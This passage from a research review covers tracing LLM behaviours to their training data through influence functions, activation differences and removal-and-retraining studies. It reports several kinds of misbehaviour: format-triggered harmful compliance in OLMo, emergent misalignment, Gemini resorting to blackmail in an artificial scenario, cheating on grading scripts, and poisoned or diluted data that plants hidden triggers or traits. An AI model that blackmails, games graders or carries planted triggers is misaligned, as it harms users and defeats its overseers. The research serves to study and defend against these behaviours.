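| Qwen3 4B, average of five benchmarks | 40% | 36% | 49% |
| Qwen3 4B, school mathematics | 13% | 18% | 22% |
| Qwen3 4B, TyDiQA | 63% | 37% | 50% |

CIGA's selections were more stable in every case except TyDiQA with Qwen3, where LESS did better. Most of the improvement came from the choice of layer. Without the text-similarity ranking, the averages were still 56 and 47 per cent. Models fine-tuned on CIGA's selections also scored slightly higher on average than those fine-tuned on LESS's. The gains over random selection were 2.1 percentage points for Llama 2 and 1.0 for Qwen3 with CIGA, and 0.7 and 0.6 with LESS.

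Stability is limited evidence, though, because a method that ignored the query would return the same selection every time and achieve an overlap of 100 per cent. CIGA also chooses its layer for stability under the kind of rewording that the test uses, so part of its advantage comes from that choice. The gains after retraining show that the selections remain useful, but Gu and colleagues changed the wording and layout of the target examples, not the type of answer. It is still unknown whether a middle layer would connect a JSON answer with a multiple-choice answer to the same question.

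### Replacing the query with a concept

A single query brings its own vocabulary and layout with it. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, therefore trace a trait, such as malice or flattery, instead of one particular text. They represent the trait by a direction $v$ in the activations of one layer, which they can find, for example, by training a simple classifier on those activations. The dot product $v \cdot a(x)$ measures how strongly the text $x$ activates the trait. They put this quantity in the place of the query's loss in the influence function:

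$$\text{score}(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta \big(v \cdot a(x)\big)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

With the minus sign, the score is positive if training on $z$ would strengthen the trait. The formula still requires a test input $x$, so part of the query remains, but the words of one answer no longer define what the method searches for.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the harmful half contained offensive opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mathematics with mistakes. They ranked the examples, removed the top-ranked ones, retrained the model and had another language model rate how "evil" its answers were. Concept Influence reduced the ratings more effectively than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets.

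In one example, the model answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, with passing remarks about identity checks, privacy and free-speech laws. For this answer, ordinary influence functions retrieved groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence retrieved groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, and most of those groups' influence came from the harmful half of the data.

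Kowal and colleagues also use the formula to derive scores that are faster to compute. They drop the curvature, then replace $M$, a matrix that links the weight gradients of the test input and the training example, with the identity. This leaves $-v \cdot \nabla_a L(z)$, the match between the trait and the training example's activation gradient. A rougher version uses $v \cdot a(z)$, which only measures how strongly the training example itself displays the trait. Scoring 1,000 examples this way took 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 for the full method.

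The matrix $M$ determines how far an update on one text carries over to another, as the similarity of activations does in the one-layer formula. Setting $M$ to the identity assumes that every update carries over equally well. This may be why the scores that take less compute did well when the training data resembled the behaviour, as with offensive opinions, but sometimes failed completely on mathematical mistakes. A wrong sum doesn't resemble evil behaviour, even if training on it makes a model behave worse. Kowal and colleagues therefore recommend activation scores when the training data and the behaviour are similar, and gradient methods when they are far apart.

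On real data the advantage was less clear. Fine-tuning a model on a public collection of conversations between people and assistants raised its harmfulness rating from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. When Kowal and colleagues kept only the safest examples, Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions for very small selections and better once the selection exceeded a tenth of the data. The simplest activation score beat both. A model trained on the 5 per cent of the data it selected followed instructions as well as one trained on the full dataset, with a harmfulness rating of 0.8.

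To use the method, the investigator must already know which trait to look for and have a direction that represents it. If the texts used to find that direction share a hostile tone as well as harmful intentions, the direction may partly encode the tone, and the definition of the concept would then confuse form with content. One could check for this with Kim and colleagues' design, by testing whether harmful texts score equally on the direction when they are written politely or rudely, and as lists or as prose.

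## What happens when the top-scoring examples are removed and the model is retrained?

Retraining a model without the top-ranked examples tests whether those examples contributed to a behaviour or only look relevant to it. Several attribution methods pass this test when the behaviour comes from an identifiable group of examples. They mostly fail on the ordinary habits of a chat assistant, perhaps because no small group of examples is responsible for them.

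### Matching differences between activations

Goodfire traced the case described at the beginning, in which preference training made OLMo 2 7B comply with certain harmful requests, but only when they included an instruction about form. The model refused every time it was asked to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but it complied in 95 of 100 attempts when "(no more than 50 words)" was added to the request.

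OLMo's developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which each training example is a prompt with an accepted and a rejected response. Goodfire represents both the behaviour and the training examples as differences between activations:

1. Find prompts that the model answers differently before and after DPO. Run both answers through the earlier model, average each answer's activations at one layer over its tokens, and subtract the earlier answer's average from the later one's.
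2. Average these differences over 150 prompts to get a single vector $v$ for the behaviour.
3. For each training pair $z$, run both responses through the same earlier model and subtract the rejected response's average from the accepted one's. Call the result $d(z)$.
4. Rank the pairs by the cosine of $v$ and $d(z)$.

Subtraction removes much of what the two responses share, such as the topic of the prompt. It also gives the score a meaningful sign, unlike RepSim's score, because swapping the accepted and rejected responses reverses $d(z)$. In each of the five top-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a crude or harmful request and the rejected one refused. In the five lowest-ranked pairs, the accepted response refused and the rejected one complied.

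A simplified version of DPO shows why such a score might predict the effect of training. For a pair $z$, the DPO loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ is a constant and $m$ measures how far training has raised the log-odds of the accepted response over the rejected one. Suppose that training can only add a term $u \cdot \bar a$ to the log probability of each response, where $\bar a$ is the response's average activation and the vector $u$ starts at zero. Then $m = u \cdot d(z)$, and the gradient at the start is

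$$\nabla_u L = -\tfrac{\beta}{2}\, d(z).$$

One step at learning rate $\eta$ changes $u$ to $\tfrac{\eta\beta}{2}\, d(z)$. If $v$ is the difference vector for a single query, this step raises the log-odds of the later, harmful answer over the earlier refusal by $\tfrac{\eta\beta}{2}\, d(z) \cdot v$. In this simplified case, the dot product of the two difference vectors ranks examples in the same order as Grad-Dot. Real training changes every layer, and Goodfire's cosine ignores the length of $d(z)$, so the actual score is only an approximation.

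The DPO dataset contains 378,000 pairs. Goodfire removed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8 per cent, and retrained the model. On 120 prompts from real users that combined a harmful request with a formatting instruction, the rate of harmful responses fell by 63 per cent. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on the same 30,000 pairs cut the rate by 78 per cent but slightly reduced performance in mathematics. Swapping the labels also trains the model to refuse those requests, so the larger reduction is not stronger evidence about the original cause.

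Goodfire compared ranking by activation differences with LESS, adapted to DPO, and with a language model that judged how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one. Activation differences reduced the behaviour most when 30,000 pairs were removed, but both alternatives did better at the smallest removal size. Ranking the whole dataset by activation differences took 12 hours on an H100 graphics processor and cost about $30. LESS took 128 hours and cost $320, and the language model cost $500.

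These costs don't include the search for the 150 prompts. Goodfire had both versions of the model answer each of 8,000 candidate requests 100 times with a formatting instruction and 100 times without. Another language model then scored all 3.2 million answers. The comparison with LESS is fair because LESS used the same 150 prompts, but the toxicity judge didn't need them.

The pairs' responses came from 20 language models. Goodfire also counted how often each model had written the accepted response in a top-ranked pair, then dropped every pair involving any of the four models with the highest counts. This gave the largest reduction, 84 per cent. But if all 20 models had contributed equally, dropping four would remove about 37 per cent of the pairs, far more than the 8 per cent removed in the other tests. Each of the four ranking methods Goodfire tried also gave a different set of four models.

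### A control with a known cause

Rosser and Lee applied removal and retraining to a wider range of behaviours. They first checked their methods on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the mixture caused emergent misalignment (harmful answers to unrelated questions), while training on harmless conversations alone did not. They ranked the 12,000 examples with each method, removed the top 6,000 and retrained the model.

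| Examples removed | Share of the risky advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.7% |
| 6,000 at random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Top 6,000 by EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Top 6,000 by activation change | 68% | 6.1% |
| Top 6,000 by a probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Top 6,000 by a language-model judge | 97% | 0.0% |
| All the risky advice | 100% | 0.0% |

The probe was a simple classifier. For each behaviour, Rosser and Lee had a larger OLMo model write responses that strongly showed it and responses that strongly lacked it, then trained the classifier to separate the two sets by their average activations. The judge was a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, that scored each training example against a description of the behaviour.

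EK-FAC, the curvature-corrected gradient score, removed more of the risky advice than the activation method did, but the model retrained after its removals gave twice as many misaligned answers. Its misalignment rate was only 1.8 percentage points lower than after random removal. Each rate comes from about 800 answers, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The gap between EK-FAC and the activation method is too large to be explained by the sampling of answers, although randomness in retraining could account for some of it.

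This result counts against influence functions. Because they estimate effects, they should remove the most damaging advice first and so do better than their recall suggests. Here the risky advice that EK-FAC missed was enough to keep most of the misalignment. The control favours the judge, though, because bad financial advice is easy to recognise by reading.

### The habits of an assistant

Rosser and Lee then used ordinary fine-tuning data for OLMo 3 7B. They started from the mid-trained model and trained LoRA matrices on about 25,000 examples, 1 per cent of the official dataset. Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that concentrates on mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning.

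The experiment tested seven behaviours that were more common after fine-tuning: using bold text and similar formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal on political questions, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests while suggesting something else. For each behaviour, a language model scored the answers to 100 questions.

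Fine-tuning examples of this kind have no rejected response to subtract, so the activation method compares the model before and after training instead. If $h_0(x)$ and $h_1(x)$ are a text's average activations in the two models, the direction for a behaviour is the average change over $K$ queries that elicit it, and an example's score is its own change along that direction:

$$v = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(h_1(q_k) - h_0(q_k)\big), \qquad \text{score}(z) = \frac{v}{|v|} \cdot \big(h_1(z) - h_0(z)\big).$$

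Rosser and Lee removed the top-scoring 10 per cent of examples for each method and behaviour, then retrained from the same starting point. In a second round they removed the top 25 per cent. For most behaviours, no method beat random removal. The exception was refusal, where the probe and the judge worked best. The probe also appeared to succeed with ethical frameworks, but the retrained model had hardly learned from its fine-tuning and resembled the starting model on every other behaviour too.

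The failure is clearest for the phrase "your feelings are valid". Only about 0.2 per cent of the examples, or roughly 50, contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", yet removing 2,500 examples did not reduce the model's use of the phrase. Rosser and Lee also tested the behaviour of presenting both sides by removing examples step by step in the judge's order. The behaviour declined, but no faster than when they removed examples at random.

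### Three possible explanations

If the behaviour survives retraining, the ranking may be bad, so the responsible examples stayed in the data. The cause may also be spread over so many examples that enough remain after a quarter are removed. Or the model may have been able to behave this way before fine-tuning, and almost any examples of an assistant at work will bring the behaviour out.

Given the control, a bad ranking is a plausible explanation for the EK-FAC result, but a less plausible one for the probe and judge results. However, the judge's instructions may have worsened its ranking for some behaviours. The judge was instructed to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference, hedging and uncritical agreement. A judge following these instructions might not rank the 50 or so examples about valid feelings first.

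To test whether any ranking could have worked, Rosser and Lee trained the model on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. The liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides still appeared. Coding problems contain little political discussion, so removing every political example from the full dataset would probably not have removed the lean. A better ranking would therefore not have changed the result of the removal test for these behaviours.

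Refusal did not increase after training on coding problems. When Rosser and Lee added the 25 per cent of the full dataset that the probe or the judge had ranked highest for refusal, refusal returned. It was more common than in the model trained on the full dataset without the top-ranked 10 per cent. The removal and addition results both implicate the top-ranked examples, which is strong evidence that refusal depends on an identifiable part of the data.

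Based on the coding result alone, the model may have had the behaviour before fine-tuning, or it may have learned it from many coding answers that each carried a faint trace of an assistant's general manner. To tell which, Rosser and Lee examined the model before fine-tuning. It often lost track of the question, which made its behaviour hard to measure, so they started its reasoning with "Okay," or counted only answers that a judge considered usable. Both adjustments moved its scores towards those of the fine-tuned model, and for some behaviours they closed the gap. Neither adjustment involves training, so fine-tuning can't have taught the model those behaviours.

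In another test, the model from before fine-tuning continued responses from the official OLMo 3 model that had been cut off just before a behaviour appeared. It showed most of the behaviours, but refusal and the remarks about valid feelings seemed to come from fine-tuning. Mid-training is a likely source of the rest, because its data included an earlier collection of assistant conversations from which the fine-tuning data was partly derived.

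If so, filtering should work better on a model without mid-training. Rosser and Lee repeated the removals for two behaviours on such a model, which needed four times as much training to become a coherent assistant. Filtering was somewhat more effective, especially for valid feelings at 10 per cent.

The evidence suggests that the model already had a liberal lean and presented both sides before fine-tuning, while its refusals came from a concentrated set of training examples. Validating feelings is harder to explain, because fine-tuning seems to have taught it, but filtering did not remove it from the mid-trained model. Either its cause is spread across many examples or none of the rankings found it.

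Only 49 per cent of the small fine-tuned model's answers counted as usable assistant responses, compared with 98 per cent for the official OLMo 3 model, so full-scale fine-tuning might give different results. The experiment also used 100 questions per behaviour, which could be too few to detect a modest advantage over random removal.

### Replacing answers instead of removing them

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, by its language-model interpretability team, divides the possible explanations more finely. ("SFT", supervised fine-tuning, means training on example responses.) It lists seven:

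1. Filters miss mild versions of the trait, which then generalise to stronger ones.
2. Responses written by a model with the same starting weights can pass on its traits even when their content is unrelated. Researchers call this subliminal learning.
3. The model met descriptions of an assistant such as Gemini in pretraining, and fine-tuning data about its own identity brings out that whole character.
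4. The fine-tuning data as a whole fits a certain kind of assistant, and that kind of assistant has the trait.
5. The fine-tuning prompts don't cover the situation, so the model falls back on habits from pretraining.
6. Certain prompts distort what the model learns, however good the responses to them are.
7. Pretraining fixed the trait, and any fine-tuning data would produce an assistant that has it.

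The team studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. The model expressed doubt that the year was 2026, resorted to blackmail in an artificial scenario designed to elicit it, and expressed negative emotion when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong. OLMo 3 did not show these traits, although the lack of blackmail was probably because it rarely noticed the opportunity.

The researchers paired 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data with responses from different models and trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on each version. The model trained on responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro doubted the date and blackmailed, while the one trained on OLMo's original responses did neither. Since only the responses had changed, neither the prompts nor pretraining alone can explain these two traits, which counts against the last three hypotheses. Negative emotion, however, fell when the prompts changed and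 depended little on the source of the responses.

Subliminal learning is also unlikely, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different starting weights. Fine-tuning probably did not activate a single Gemini character that includes all three traits, since the traits responded differently. The main remaining explanations for date confusion and blackmail are mild examples and the general character of the responses.

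The team then looked for the responsible prompts. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the two responses mentioned a date. Training on OLMo's responses to these prompts and Gemini's to the rest eliminated the date confusion, and training on Gemini's responses to these prompts and OLMo's to the rest produced it. But when the researchers dropped the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's responses to the rest, the confusion remained almost unchanged. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts whose responses involved role-play.

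A removal test would therefore have suggested that the date prompts did not cause the trait, although changing the responses to them was enough to switch it on or off. Google DeepMind suggests that once the direct examples are gone, related behaviour elsewhere in the data produces the trait instead. Replacing the responses prevents this by giving the model several hundred examples of the opposite behaviour, so the result shows that these prompts can control the trait, but not that they were its only source.

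If any 2,000 of Gemini's responses were enough to produce a trait in full, removing 734 of 10,000 would have no effect, and neither would removing 2,500 chosen by the best possible method. The linear estimates behind gradient scores cannot represent such a threshold, as with the silver pairs. Random mixtures of the two sets of responses suggest that the traits also differ in how many Gemini responses they need. Date confusion rose steadily with the share of Gemini responses, while a small share seemed to be enough for blackmail. Using Gemini's responses on just 89 safety prompts, less than 1 per cent of the data, increased blackmail.

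These results seem to conflict with the finding that coding problems alone bring out most of OLMo's habits, but the two studies examined different kinds of behaviour. Many assistants present both sides of an issue, so data from almost any assistant could bring out that habit. Doubting the date is more specific to Gemini, and training on responses from two other models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, did not produce it. A developer could remove such a trait by using responses from a different model, even where filtering the original responses fails.

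### Harmless examples that activate harmful ones

Removing examples can also give misleading results when the examples work only in combination. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, each with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. Trained on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers about 7 per cent of the time when given that instruction, roughly the same as before training. The rate rose to 16 per cent when the cheating examples made up 20 per cent of the data and the rest were honest solutions with an ordinary instruction.

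Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the cheating examples, the task and the special instruction always occur together, so the data can't show which one goes with the bad behaviour, and training tends to link the behaviour to the task. The honest examples contain the same kind of task without the instruction, so including them shifts the link to the instruction, which becomes a hidden trigger.

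Removing either group would therefore remove the effect. By the counterfactual definition, the honest solutions contributed to the misalignment as much as the cheating did, though a person or a language-model judge reading them would find nothing wrong. An example's influence depends on the rest of the training set, so a score for one mixture may not hold for another. Clarke and colleagues showed the effect in small models and on datasets built for the purpose, and nobody yet knows how often it occurs in ordinary data.

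### Adding up scores over regions of the corpus

When many documents share responsibility for an ability, one can score groups of them instead of looking for the few most important. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, did this for OLMo 3 7B. They sorted web documents from its pretraining data by 24 topics and 24 formats, which gives 576 regions, such as question-and-answer forums about social life. From most regions they drew 10,000 documents, for a total of 5.68 million. They scored each document with TrackStar against the questions in a benchmark and averaged the scores by region:

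$$\bar s_{b,k} = \frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{z \in D_k} \frac{1}{|Q_b|}\sum_{q \in Q_b} \text{score}(z, q),$$

where $D_k$ is the set of documents in region $k$ and $Q_b$ the set of questions in benchmark $b$.

If the errors in the individual scores are independent, averaging 10,000 scores shrinks the typical error by a factor of 100. Averaging does not reduce errors that the documents in a region share. A bias toward a certain layout would remain, for example, because layout partly defines these regions.

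The queries came from four multiple-choice benchmarks. SocialIQA tests reasoning about everyday social situations, ARC-Challenge tests scientific reasoning, and two parts of MMLU test knowledge of the social sciences and of science and mathematics. Documentation was the most influential format for all but SocialIQA, which drew more on customer support, literature and writing about social life. Across the 576 regions, SocialIQA's scores correlated at most 0.22 with those of any other benchmark, while the other three benchmarks' scores correlated at least 0.53 with one another. The scores for social-science knowledge were therefore more similar to those for scientific reasoning than to those for social reasoning.

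The most extreme region for SocialIQA combined literature with customer support and scored 16 standard deviations above the average. The same region was strongly negative for both parts of MMLU. It is unclear what this region contains or why it should matter so much. The contrast between whole profiles is more convincing because it does not depend on one region. Even so, SocialIQA's questions are short narratives about people, so the scores might favour literature and social life because those texts resemble the questions.

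Matlin and colleagues could not retrain a model of this size for every region, so they used unlearning on the finished base model, with a method meant to preserve its general ability. Within each of the 24 topics, they compared unlearning the highest-scoring documents with unlearning random ones. For SocialIQA, the high-scoring documents caused clearly larger drops in accuracy. The evidence was weak for science and mathematics knowledge, and there was no significant effect for social-science knowledge. For ARC-Challenge, unlearning the high-scoring documents typically did slightly less damage than unlearning random ones. *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), by OLMo's developer Ai2, describes only the successful test on literature and social reasoning.

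Because both sets of documents come from the same topic, the comparison tests the ranking within a topic. It provides less support for the map, in which literature matters more than, for example, industrial writing. Unlearning is also an easier test for a gradient score to pass than retraining. Isonuma and Titov showed that the first small step of unlearning changes the query's loss in proportion to Grad-Dot, which favors gradient scores as predictors of the result. A model retrained without the documents could still learn the same skill from other parts of the corpus.

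### Traits with no visible examples

*GhostBusters*, by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, studies distillation, where a student model trains on a teacher's responses. The student can inherit the teacher's unwanted traits even after developers remove every response that obviously shows them. The test data, Phantom Transfer, includes responses from teachers with a planted trait and from teachers without one. The proposed method, GradDiff, identifies the planted trait without needing a description of it in advance. This addresses an earlier problem than attribution, since every removal test above began with a known behaviour.

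In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models to continue lists of random numbers between 0 and 999. They used gradient scores to estimate, to first order, how much training on each number would push the model towards naming a particular animal, such as the elephant, as its favourite. They then trained the original model again on the same lists but left the numbers that pushed against "elephant" out of the loss. The retrained model's stated favourite changed to the elephant.

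No reader or language-model judge could have picked out those numbers, and BM25 would have had nothing to match. The result suggests that first-order scores can identify causes spread thinly over a dataset, at least when the target is one short answer and the experimenter can leave out many small contributions at once. Long and Paulo describe their findings as preliminary and do not know why the method works. The most effective numbers varied between models, and even between training runs of the same model with different random seeds or data orders, so scores from one run may not reliably predict the effect of the same data in another.
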